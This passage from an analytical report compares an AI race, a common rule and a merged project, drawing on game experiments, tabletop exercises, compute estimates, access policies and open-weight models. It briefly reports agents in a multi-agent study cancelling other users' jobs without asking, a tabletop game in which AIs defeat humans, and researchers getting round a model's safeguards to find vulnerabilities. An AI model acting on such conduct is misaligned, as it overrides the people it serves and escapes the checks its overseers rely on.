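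If players reliably adopt whichever strategy earns more, the most common strategy depends on the maximum risk. At 10 per cent, most players always choose Unsafe. At 60 per cent, most open with Unsafe and then copy their opponent, and at 90 per cent, most open with Safe and then copy their opponent. Players who always choose Safe never become common, because a player who opens with Unsafe and then copies them beats them by half a step every time.

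Opening with Safe does well when the risk of a setback is 90 per cent, for a reason specific to this game. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, the copier falls half a step behind in the first round and stays there. It loses the prize but never risks a setback, and a narrow defeat is then worth more than a win. An AI company that narrowly lost a race could not count on the same protection.

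This version of the model also predicts that players will almost never choose Unsafe at 90 per cent, whereas real players did so more than half the time. To fit the data better, Fernández Domingos and Han had to make copying much less reliable. In the fitted version, a player who compares their own strategy with one that earns 50 points more switches to it only 62 per cent of the time, not far from the 50 per cent expected by chance. The model shows that tit-for-tat could sustain unsafe development among people with no special taste for risk. However, it is not an independent test, because Fernández Domingos and Han chose the four strategies to match behaviour they had already seen.

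### Role-playing exercises

Players in role-playing exercises are often closer to power than people recruited through Prolific. They can also negotiate, threaten or propose something the designers did not expect. In Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and AI companies. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within about an hour, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The game's facilitators have overseen at least 43 sessions over four years.

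RAND runs a larger programme. Girven, who works on it, counted 52 two-hour sessions in one year. They used nine scenarios and took more than 1,400 hours of players' time, which works out at about 13 players a session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total number of sessions in the hundreds. Many of these exercises are not about races. For example, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, report on ten sessions about an AI-designed virus, with 119 officials, analysts and other specialists. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, had 15 to 20 senior officials at a time play cabinet ministers in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

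Two Moonshots is the RAND scenario closest to a race. Another report titled *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six sessions in which players advised the American president. The players first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then announced that it had already built AGI and asked the government for help.

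Players often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving companies access to classified data. Players disagreed about China. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's, while those more concerned with safety than anything else were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

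This is roughly what the two-country model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* predicts. The exercise also showed that well-informed people given the same briefing can disagree about how much the winner would gain. They also had to decide whether to believe China's timetable and the company's claim. A government considering a treaty or a joint project would have to judge similar claims, so better ways to check them would be useful under any arrangement.

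The outcome of a tabletop exercise can depend heavily on which player the designers make cautious. In one exercise from the AI Futures Project, the American government was unusually worried about AI and led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans easily kept control. In another, the Chinese government was worried and competent, the other players behaved roughly as expected, and the AIs won easily. The difference may be due to China having much less leverage than the United States, but two sessions are too few to tell.

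Such games are weak evidence of what governments would do. Players do not risk losing an election or a war, and a two-hour game leaves no time for bureaucratic obstruction. The results also depend heavily on the choices of designers and moderators. In Paris, a moderator decided that the export ban made an invasion more likely. Two Moonshots begins with intelligence that China is racing to AGI, though Rendall and colleagues found no clear public sign of this. An exercise that assumes a race can help officials think about how to respond to one, but it cannot show that a race would start. Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness", and the exercises seem much better suited to that.

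### One AI agent for everyone or one each

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a person's behalf. In each scenario, several users had to share something that could not satisfy them all, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The study compared a single agent serving every user with a team in which each user had their own agent and the agents could message one another. It used up to five models and 77 scenarios.

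The single agent usually did better for the group. These are the results for Claude Opus 5:

| Shared resource | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible result | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for software changes | Share of the best possible result | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar, with each patient's details spread over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

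In a fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and the single agent met a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. The teams failed in different ways. When agents shared a computing budget, many in the larger teams did nothing. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without asking, though this usually coincided with a higher total score. In the group bookings, an agent often completed the order before reading a message that would have changed it.

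These results concern how people use AI models, not who develops them. In each comparison, the same company's model played both the single agent and the members of the team. A worldwide monopoly could have all these problems if it gave every user a separate agent. Customers of competing companies could also agree to let one agent manage their shared calendar. So the experiment is not evidence that a single laboratory would build better or safer models than several.

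Most of the remedies kept the separate agents. In the software queue, teams did better than the single agent once they knew which changes mattered most and which one to drop. With stricter booking instructions, the Opus 5 teams in the clinic succeeded 95 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for a single agent without those instructions. Putting one agent in charge helped with the computing budget, but letting only a leader complete the group bookings made almost no difference. Blocking the group booking until the agent had read its messages helped more.

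This is at most weak support for a common rule over a merger. Clear instructions achieved most of what a single decision-maker did, but an agent has little reason to disobey a new instruction, whereas a company could gain a great deal by breaking a limit on its development speed.

### How experts rank the dangers

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and can change their answers. The experts considered 24 risks, including "competitive dynamics", in which a race between companies or states leads them to release unsafe systems, and "power centralization", in which AI concentrates power and wealth in a few hands.

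| Risk | Severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | With practical precautions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

Competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks tied for the highest severity, followed by power centralization. Without precautions, the table's small differences between competitive dynamics and power centralization mean little, because the margins of error overlap widely. With precautions, the experts expected the danger from competition to fall by more than half and the danger from concentrated power by only about two-fifths.

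That is a reason to try regulating the race between companies before merging them. A merger might replace a danger that experts think governments can reduce with one they think is harder to reduce. But the survey did not ask about a merger or a joint project, and its description of concentrated power fits today's large companies as well as a government monopoly. Saeri and colleagues also described the precautions only as pragmatic and cost-effective, so some experts may have imagined a limit on the pace of development and others a few safety tests.

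The percentages are probably less informative than the rankings. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or a financial loss of over $100 billion, so experts may have had quite different events in mind. They also rated only the risks they knew about. When Saeri and colleagues let everyone choose three top concerns from the full list, power centralization came second, chosen by 23.5 per cent, and competitive dynamics was not in the top five. Specialists in competition may understand the danger better than their colleagues do, or they may have chosen their field because it already worried them.

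### Testing a race against a rule and a merger

None of these studies puts the same people into a race, then under a common rule, then into a merged project. Researchers could adapt Fernández Domingos and Han's game to do this fairly cheaply. In the race, pairs would play as before. The common rule would limit how often each player may choose Unsafe, and the experimenters would vary the chance of catching a player who broke it. In the merged project, the two players would vote on each move and share the prize.

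A setback would need to hurt both players, and preferably some bystanders with no vote. If the maximum risk is 10 per cent, two players who always choose Unsafe can expect 61 points each, compared with 59 if they always choose Safe, so even a merged pair would have little financial reason to be careful. At 60 per cent, a merged pair would lose heavily by always choosing Unsafe, so if it still acted recklessly, the cause would have to be something other than rivalry.

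In another version, one partner in the merged project could take the whole prize at the end, as the United States did with atomic research in 1946. Players who expected this might refuse to merge or secretly keep their own project.

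## Scale and the effect of pooling compute

The most concrete argument for merging AI developers is that together they could train a larger model than any of them could alone. How much larger depends on how much computing power they have already bought and how much of it one project could use at once.

### What the rivals have bought

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) cites April forecasts of nearly $700 billion in AI capital spending for 2026 by the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud data centres. By October, Fortune had reported plans totalling about $740 billion for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone. Some of this money goes on leases, power contracts and maintenance rather than chips.

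Analysts compare different kinds of chip by converting them into H100-equivalents, based on an Nvidia chip that can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. The table gives estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) of how many the leading developers were using at that time for research, training and serving customers.

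| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The five together probably used less than half of the AI chips running worldwide. Much of the rest was presumably used to recommend posts and advertisements, generate images and video, or run open-weight models.

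The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The training compute of frontier language models has grown faster, about fivefold a year since 2020. Training compute can grow faster than chip supply for a while if developers take a larger share of the chips.

The largest data centre is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI puts it at 1,246 megawatts and about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, almost as much compute as OpenAI used in total a year earlier. In August, when the site was about three-quarters of that size, Epoch AI estimated its capital cost at $35.8 billion. According to Epoch AI, the size of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and sites used by Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta have all held the record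 in that time.

Training runs are harder to observe than buildings. The largest known run in Epoch AI's undated summary of its findings is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Little information has been available about how private models are trained since early 2025, so newer ones may well have used more compute. Colossus 2 could certainly support a larger run. If all its chips ran at 40 per cent of their top speed for 100 days, they would perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times what Grok 4 needed. In practice, SpaceXAI shares the site with Anthropic and the software company Cursor, and all three have other uses for the chips.

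Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries, including all of Europe. If these other countries had pooled every AI chip on their territory, they would have had around 3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI had. But many of those chips presumably belong to American cloud companies, so a partnership of mid-sized economies could not simply claim them.

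### How much time a merger saves

Because compute grows every year anyway, a merger mostly brings forward something that would have happened later. If it multiplies a developer's compute by *k*, and training compute grows *g*-fold a year, the time it saves in years is

log *k* / log *g*.

If three equal developers merge, the compute available to one project triples. When compute grows fourfold a year, tripling it is equivalent to 0.79 years of growth (log 3 / log 4). At the current fivefold rate, it is equivalent to 0.68 years. The table also shows the effect if growth in training compute slows to the growth rate of chip sales.

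| Growth in training compute | Time saved with 3 times the compute | Time saved with 10 times the compute |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5-fold a year | 8 months | 17 months |
| 4-fold a year | 10 months | 20 months |
| 2.5-fold a year | 14 months | 30 months |

A merger is therefore worth more when growth is slow, and growth at the frontier may have to slow. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the two largest developers start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's total triples. Within five years they would use about 80 per cent of the total, and after that they could grow little faster than the chip industry.

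Real developers have unequal amounts of compute. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together had 2.6 times OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, a gain equivalent to seven months of growth at the current rate. Adding Meta and SpaceXAI raises the multiple to 3.5 and the gain to about nine months. Merging all five would therefore have met MacAskill's target of a threefold increase, but not his target of a tenfold one. Ten times OpenAI's compute would have been 17 million H100-equivalents, roughly the combined capacity of every AI chip in the world.

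A centralised project could still train a model ten times larger by giving one run a bigger share of its chips, but separate companies could do that too, and they have not always found it worthwhile. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, though Epoch AI expected the upward trend to resume. Better algorithms also contribute to progress, so an eight-month lead in compute would probably produce a shorter lead in capability.

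A cautious project could use the time to pause for about eight months and still train as large a model as its members would have trained separately. This pause is shorter than the one-year delay in the milder version of Gan's common rule.

Forethought worried that China would respond to an American merger by merging its own companies. A merger that pooled all the AI compute in China at the end of 2025 would have had about 2 million H100-equivalents, only slightly more than OpenAI alone. Epoch AI's median estimate is that about a third of this compute was smuggled in. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would add to the total.

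The calculation also assumes that a merged project can use all its chips as one machine. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. A government that took over both developers would acquire their researchers, models and rental contracts, but it would need the cloud companies as well to control the chips. The hardware is also spread over many sites and comes in several designs. OpenAI has relied mainly on Nvidia chips, while Anthropic also uses Google's and Amazon's own. Engineers would have to adapt their training software before these chips could train one model together, and that work could easily use up some of the months saved.

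Rivals already pool some compute through the market. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first Colossus data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the second, for up to $15 billion a year. Chips can therefore move to the developer with the most use for them without a merger, if the owner is willing to help a competitor.

### Repeated research

Sharing the fixed cost of training saves less than one might expect, because the final training run is a small part of the cost of a model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, including about $500 million on the final runs for the models it released. The rest went on experiments, basic research, generating synthetic training data and similar work. The estimate covers one company in one year, and Epoch AI inferred the cost of the final runs from the models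 OpenAI released.

By 2025, serving customers took about half of OpenAI's compute, and research took the rest. If final training runs still accounted for a tenth of the research compute, they used only about 5 per cent of the total. Whether a merger saves much compute therefore depends on how many of each other's experiments the rivals repeat.

Suppose three developers each use 90 units of compute on experiments and 10 on a final run, making 300 units in all. If none of their experiments overlap, a merged laboratory that trains one model saves only the two extra final runs, or 20 units. If half of each developer's experimental compute goes to experiments that all three run, the merged laboratory also saves 90 units of repeated work, for a total of 110, or 37 per cent. Companies keep many of their results private, especially their failures, so outsiders cannot easily tell which case is closer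 to the truth.

Companies avoid some of the repetition even without a merger. Epoch AI points out that a competitor who learns what works at the frontier could copy the result for a fraction of the original cost. Published papers, open weights and researchers who change jobs all spread this knowledge. A merger would spread it faster, but the savings would be smaller than if every company had to discover everything for itself.

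Repeated work can also serve as a check, because two laboratories that reach a result separately are less likely to have made the same mistake. A second opinion is most useful on questions that nobody can settle by running a program, such as whether a new model is safe to release. A merged laboratory could assign two independent teams to those questions and answer the others once, sharing the results, but its managers would have to resist cutting the second team whenever chips were scarce.

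Rivals also try different things. Epoch AI suggests that developers with little compute have more reason to try unusual ideas that might save a lot of it, and cites DeepSeek's innovations as examples. Developers with the most compute may prefer proven methods because a failed training run at their scale is so expensive, but they can also run more experiments to test whether an idea works at scale. A merged project could run even more of these experiments but would lose more from a bad final run, so it might explore widely at small scale and be conservative about its largest models.

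### A national project and a small European one

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated how large a training run the United States could complete if its government pooled private computing power and spent on the scale of the Apollo programme. Apollo cost about 0.8 per cent of national income at its peak, and the same share today would be $244 billion a year. They forecast that such a project could complete a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of the trend. This would be 500 times larger than the biggest run known in July 2025.

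They calculated the size of the run in two ways. Three years of Apollo-level spending would buy enough chips to perform about 1.2 × 10^29 operations in 100 days. Extrapolating Nvidia's sales to American companies gave 27 million H100-equivalents and about 3 × 10^29 operations. They thought consolidation without any extra spending would multiply the largest developer's compute by four or five and bring progress forward by about a year. The later estimates for the five leading developers imply a slightly smaller gain, though a national project could also take chips from companies that do not build frontier models.

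The United States has not founded such a project, so the forecast remains untested, but some of its inputs now look too low. In the first quarter of 2026, investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4 per cent of American GDP, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Private companies were already investing a much larger share of GDP than the government spent on Apollo.

The supply of chips has also exceeded the forecast. If 72 per cent of the chips sold by the end of 2025 were in the United States, the country had about 14 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, and at that rate the American total would reach about 37 million by the end of 2026. This comparison somewhat overstates how far supply has exceeded the forecast, because it includes the Google and Amazon chips that Berg and Ho left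 out, and some of the chips sold are not yet running.

Electricity is a bigger obstacle, at least for a project on a single site. Berg and Ho calculated that their run would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They thought the government could supply it by giving the project priority for new gas-fired power stations. Colossus 2 has about 1.2 gigawatts, and the largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) will have about 2.3 when it is finished in 2028. The 99 data centres that Epoch AI tracks total 15.7 gigawatts, so a project could find enough power by linking distant sites. A new gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so a project that started building one now would miss the 2027 date.

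Even with enough chips and power, developers usually do smaller test runs before a very large one, and Berg and Ho warned that these take time. The training run they forecast would use 400 times the compute of Grok 4, which would take 3.7 years to reach at the current growth rate. Reaching it by the end of 2027 therefore looks unrealistic, although the money and chips arrived sooner than Berg and Ho expected. Competition between developers has produced the spending that they thought would require a national programme, so the main thing a government could still contribute is pooling the developers' compute.

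Governments can also pool compute and still have very little of it. At 10^15 operations a second and 40 per cent utilisation, the European Future AI Initiative's planned 100 million hours of chip time a year come to

10^8 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 1.44 × 10^26 FLOP.

If the laboratory spent the entire year's allocation on one model, it would use 29 per cent of the compute that went into Grok 4. The run would just pass 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025, as the first run to pass that level. If the laboratory kept nine-tenths of the allocation for experiments, as OpenAI did in 2024, its final runs would use less compute than GPT-4 did. Even with chips three times as fast, the whole allocation would fall slightly short of the compute used for Grok 4. Colossus 2 provides the equivalent of 100 million H100-hours in less than three days.

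### Investment after a merger

A merger raises compute once, but any effect it has on investment continues every year. Suppose three equal developers would each have increased their training compute fivefold a year. If their merged project increases its compute only fourfold a year, it trains larger models than any of them would have alone for about five years, and smaller ones after that. If the increase is only 2.5-fold a year, the advantage lasts 19 months.

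Much of the present growth seems to depend on rivalry. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on chips and data centres between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Investors provide this money partly because they hope to own the winner, and each company has to keep up with the others' purchases. A single project would have no competitors to match, and private investors would have less reason to contribute if governments limited its profits.

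Customer demand would remain, however. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and a sole seller would take over such customers. More than half of the world's AI chips are used for other work, so cloud companies would keep buying them whoever built the frontier model. A merger would probably reduce investment in the largest training runs more than investment in AI as a whole.

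Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's plans that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth at the frontier. That could change, since the five largest cloud companies' capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. To keep increasing their spending, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or find outside investors. A government can borrow more than any company, but it would have to win the approval of voters who may prefer to spend the money on other things.

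Chips are already scarce. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes growing strain on the supply of advanced processors, memory and packaging for AI chips. Axios reports that even record spending does not buy enough compute to meet demand, and the hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30 per cent by May 2026. Merging developers does not produce more chips. A single buyer might pay less because its members would no longer bid against one another, and a government could give it priority, but every extra chip for the project would come from another user.

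While this shortage lasts, a modest fall in investment might barely change the number of chips in use, because other buyers would take the chips the merged project did not buy. The effect would come later, when chip makers decide how many factories to build. They expand when they expect several large customers to compete for their output, so a single customer that may choose to slow down gives them good reason to build less.

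## Access and specialisation under rival and shared models

The developer of the largest model also decides who may use it. In 2026, developers released frontier models in four main ways, which differ in what users can change and who can revoke access.

| Form of access | Who can use the model | What users can change | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Customers in supported countries | Instructions and settings | The developer or its government |
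| Vetted access | Approved applicants | The same, with fewer safeguards | The developer or its government |
| Government-first access | Officials and partners they approve, then others | The same | The government, in practice |
| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware | Almost everything | Nobody |

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company sells the same underlying model as two products, at the same price but with different access rules. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and is open to all users. Organisations that want Mythos 5.2 for security or biomedical work have to apply for access.

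The safeguards also block some harmless requests. When Anthropic launched the first version in June, questions on sensitive topics went to a weaker model instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average, but a security engineer presumably triggers the safeguards far more often than a novelist does.

Vetting can also exclude whole governments. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reports that the EU did not get access to Anthropic's Mythos, although OpenAI had shared a cybersecurity model with EU authorities days earlier. Rivalry helped here, because a government that one company turned down could go to another.

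Government-first access is newer. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes as the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI began with about 20 government-approved partners, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that the company complied but objected to the practice becoming the long-term default, arguing that it keeps the best tools from the people who need them.

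In August the leading companies agreed to a voluntary framework under which officials can review a model for up to 30 days before release. The administration does not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot tell which models it covers or which "trusted partners" get early access (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Thirty days is about a quarter of closed models' average lead over open ones, so early access could be valuable to a bank or a software company. A shared international project would probably also give some users access before others, starting with member governments, though a treaty could at least make the order public.

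### When a government withdraws a model

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for every customer, including Americans.

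The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If it is right, the order took a product off the market but left much the same capability available in other models.

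The government restored access in stages. On June 26 it let Anthropic supply Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department can withdraw access again.

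GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found no publicly released model that was delayed or withheld in the EU or UK in the first five months of 2026. It suggests that American security concerns may now be a greater barrier than European regulation, which used to be the usual explanation for late releases in Europe. Companies also impose their own restrictions. In September 2025 Anthropic announced that it would not serve companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate.

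Customers who lost Fable in June could use an older Claude model, a competitor's service or open weights. If one project had built the only frontier model, the same order would have left them with nothing comparable. Partner countries in an allied project might have a treaty right to the model, but that right would be much more useful if some of them could also run it on their own territory.

### Open weights and their lag

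Open-weight models are the only ones that a foreign government cannot switch off. How far they trail depends on what researchers measure.

| Measurement | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---:|
| Epoch AI, general index, October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| UK government's AI institute, cybersecurity, August 2026 | 4–7 months |
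| Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The first three figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and the fourth from Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The last two come from *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 benchmarks, 8 of them private. Developers can tune a model towards a test whose questions they have seen, so the figures from private benchmarks are probably closer to what a user would notice. Even the four-month average lag is a noticeable difference in quality, which Epoch AI equates to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

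Running these models is expensive. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, according to the investor Tunguz. At half a byte per parameter, they fill 1,400 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so loading the model alone would take at least 18 chips. Most people will therefore use Kimi K3 through a hosting company. They still benefit from the open weights, since several hosts can offer the same model and a dissatisfied customer can switch to another host.

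Challengers publish their models' weights largely to attract users, and they can stop doing so. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, as available only through Meta's own service. Alibaba also kept its largest Qwen3 model closed. A shared project could adopt a policy of publishing its weights, but its members would face the same security objections as a company. A ban on rival training would also stop new open releases above the limit.

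### What competition has done to prices

AI companies charge by the token, and Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that the price per token fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Prices fell more slowly within a given class of model. Economy models halved in price every 1.10 years and mid-tier models every 1.55 years, or annual falls of 47 and 36 per cent.

Prices fall faster still for a fixed level of performance. An Epoch AI study found that the price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, and that the rate on other tests ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. In a later article, Epoch AI put the trend at 5- to 10-fold a year, but warned that small models trained on a larger model's answers do disproportionately well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle, so part of the saving may not be real.

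The best models have become cheaper more gradually. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens in June 2026. The September version had the same base price, but Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports a 75 per cent cut in the charge for reusing text the model had already processed. Anthropic estimated in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) that this would save 25 per cent on typical work. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the base price fell to $8 and $40 in November. If the September saving still applies and tasks need as many tokens as before, typical work costs about 40 per cent less than it did in June.

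Better chips and algorithms would have lowered costs even without competition. Competition mainly affects how much of the saving reaches customers. In the simplest textbook case, where demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a monopolist passes on half of any cut in costs. If the cost of an answer falls from $10 to $2, the monopolist lowers its price by $4, while companies in close competition have to lower theirs by nearly $8.

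In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) give some direct evidence of this pressure. They judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue, and report that companies are competing harder for users. Any host can sell an open model, so its price tends towards the cost of running it. A closed developer can then charge a high premium only for work that open models cannot yet do. A shared project could sell at cost, which would be better for users than ordinary competition, but there would be no rival's prices against which to check whether its costs were reasonable.

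### Models built with public money

Several publicly funded groups have already trained language models, some across borders. The table below lists four of them. The compute figures use the standard approximation of six operations per parameter per training token.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training compute | Languages | Licence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| BLOOM | 2022 | 176 billion | 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 46 | Open, with banned uses |
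| EuroLLM-22B | 2025 | 22 billion | 5.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 35 | Apache 2.0 |
| Apertus 70B | 2025 | 70 billion | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Over 1,000 | Apache 2.0 |
| SEA-LION v4 | 2025 | 27 billion | Adapts Google's Gemma 3 | 11 | Google's Gemma terms |

More than 1,000 researchers worked on BigScience's model, BLOOM, with a computing grant worth about €3 million. BLOOM was about the same size as OpenAI's GPT-3, released two years earlier. Eight months after BLOOM's release, OpenAI launched GPT-4, which by Epoch AI's estimate took more than 50 times as much compute. BigScience showed that a large, loosely organised collaboration could finish a model, but it had no budget to train a successor.

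Two Swiss universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre developed Apertus. About 40 per cent of its training text is in languages other than English, and the team published its weights, code and data recipe. In the project's technical report, the 70-billion-parameter model averaged 67.5 per cent on a set of general language tests, compared with 67.3 for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and 69.8 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. Those two models were about a year old by then, and neither had been the best available when it was released.

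Lack of compute does not fully explain that gap. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than Apertus used, yet Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K2.5 uses only a small part of its weights for each token, which saves computation, and Moonshot's engineers presumably did much more training after the initial stage. The Apertus team also left out text whose owners had opted out, and a public project that does this will have less data to train on.

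The Apertus run took about 6 million chip-hours. The European Future AI Initiative's planned 100 million hours a year would cover 16 such runs, so Europe could train many more models like Apertus. But it would need to improve its methods, and attract the people who know them, before any of these models came close to the frontier.

EuroLLM covers all 24 official EU languages and 11 others. It is much smaller than Apertus, which makes it cheap to run for translation or simple questions, but it cannot replace a frontier model for difficult work.

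AI Singapore, a national research programme, trained the first version of its SEA-LION language model from scratch in 2023, then switched to adapting open models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. Version 4 ranked first among open models under 200 billion parameters on AI Singapore's own tests of Southeast Asian languages. Adapting open models was probably a good choice for a programme with S$70 million to spend, but Singapore now depends on foreign companies continuing to publish their models' weights.

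Some Europeans still want to build frontier models. Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) calls for an international lab with public and private money, modelled on the aircraft maker that European governments set up to compete with Boeing. A commentary from VUB, a university in Brussels, questions whether building a European model is the wise response. It argues that Europe should instead bargain collectively for access, using as leverage the American companies' need for European customers and America's reliance on Dutch chip-making machines. Bargaining is cheaper and could start now, but it would not have helped on June 12, when the order took effect immediately.

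### Small languages and narrow fields

A model has a limited number of weights, and everything it learns has to share them. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2020) measured this by training models of the same size on different numbers of languages. Going from 7 languages to 100 lowered average accuracy on a reasoning test from 71.8 to 67.7 per cent. The paper called this effect the curse of multilinguality and found that it was smaller in larger models.

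Sharing a model between languages can also help, because the model can apply what it learns from one language to another. Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, trained more than 10,000 small models on over 250 languages. For languages with little text, adding a moderate amount of text from other languages helped as much as having up to 33 per cent more of their own. The benefit was greatest when the languages were related. Languages with plenty of text, such as English, consistently did worse when trained with others.

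How much scale is needed to offset the curse? Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, estimated this from 774 training experiments. A developer who doubles the number of languages needs 1.18 times as many parameters and 1.66 times as much training text to keep performance level. Since compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by text, each doubling costs

1.18 × 1.66 = 1.96

times as much compute. Going from 50 languages to 400 takes three doublings, or 7.5 times the compute. At the current fivefold annual growth in training compute, the frontier grows that much in about 15 months.

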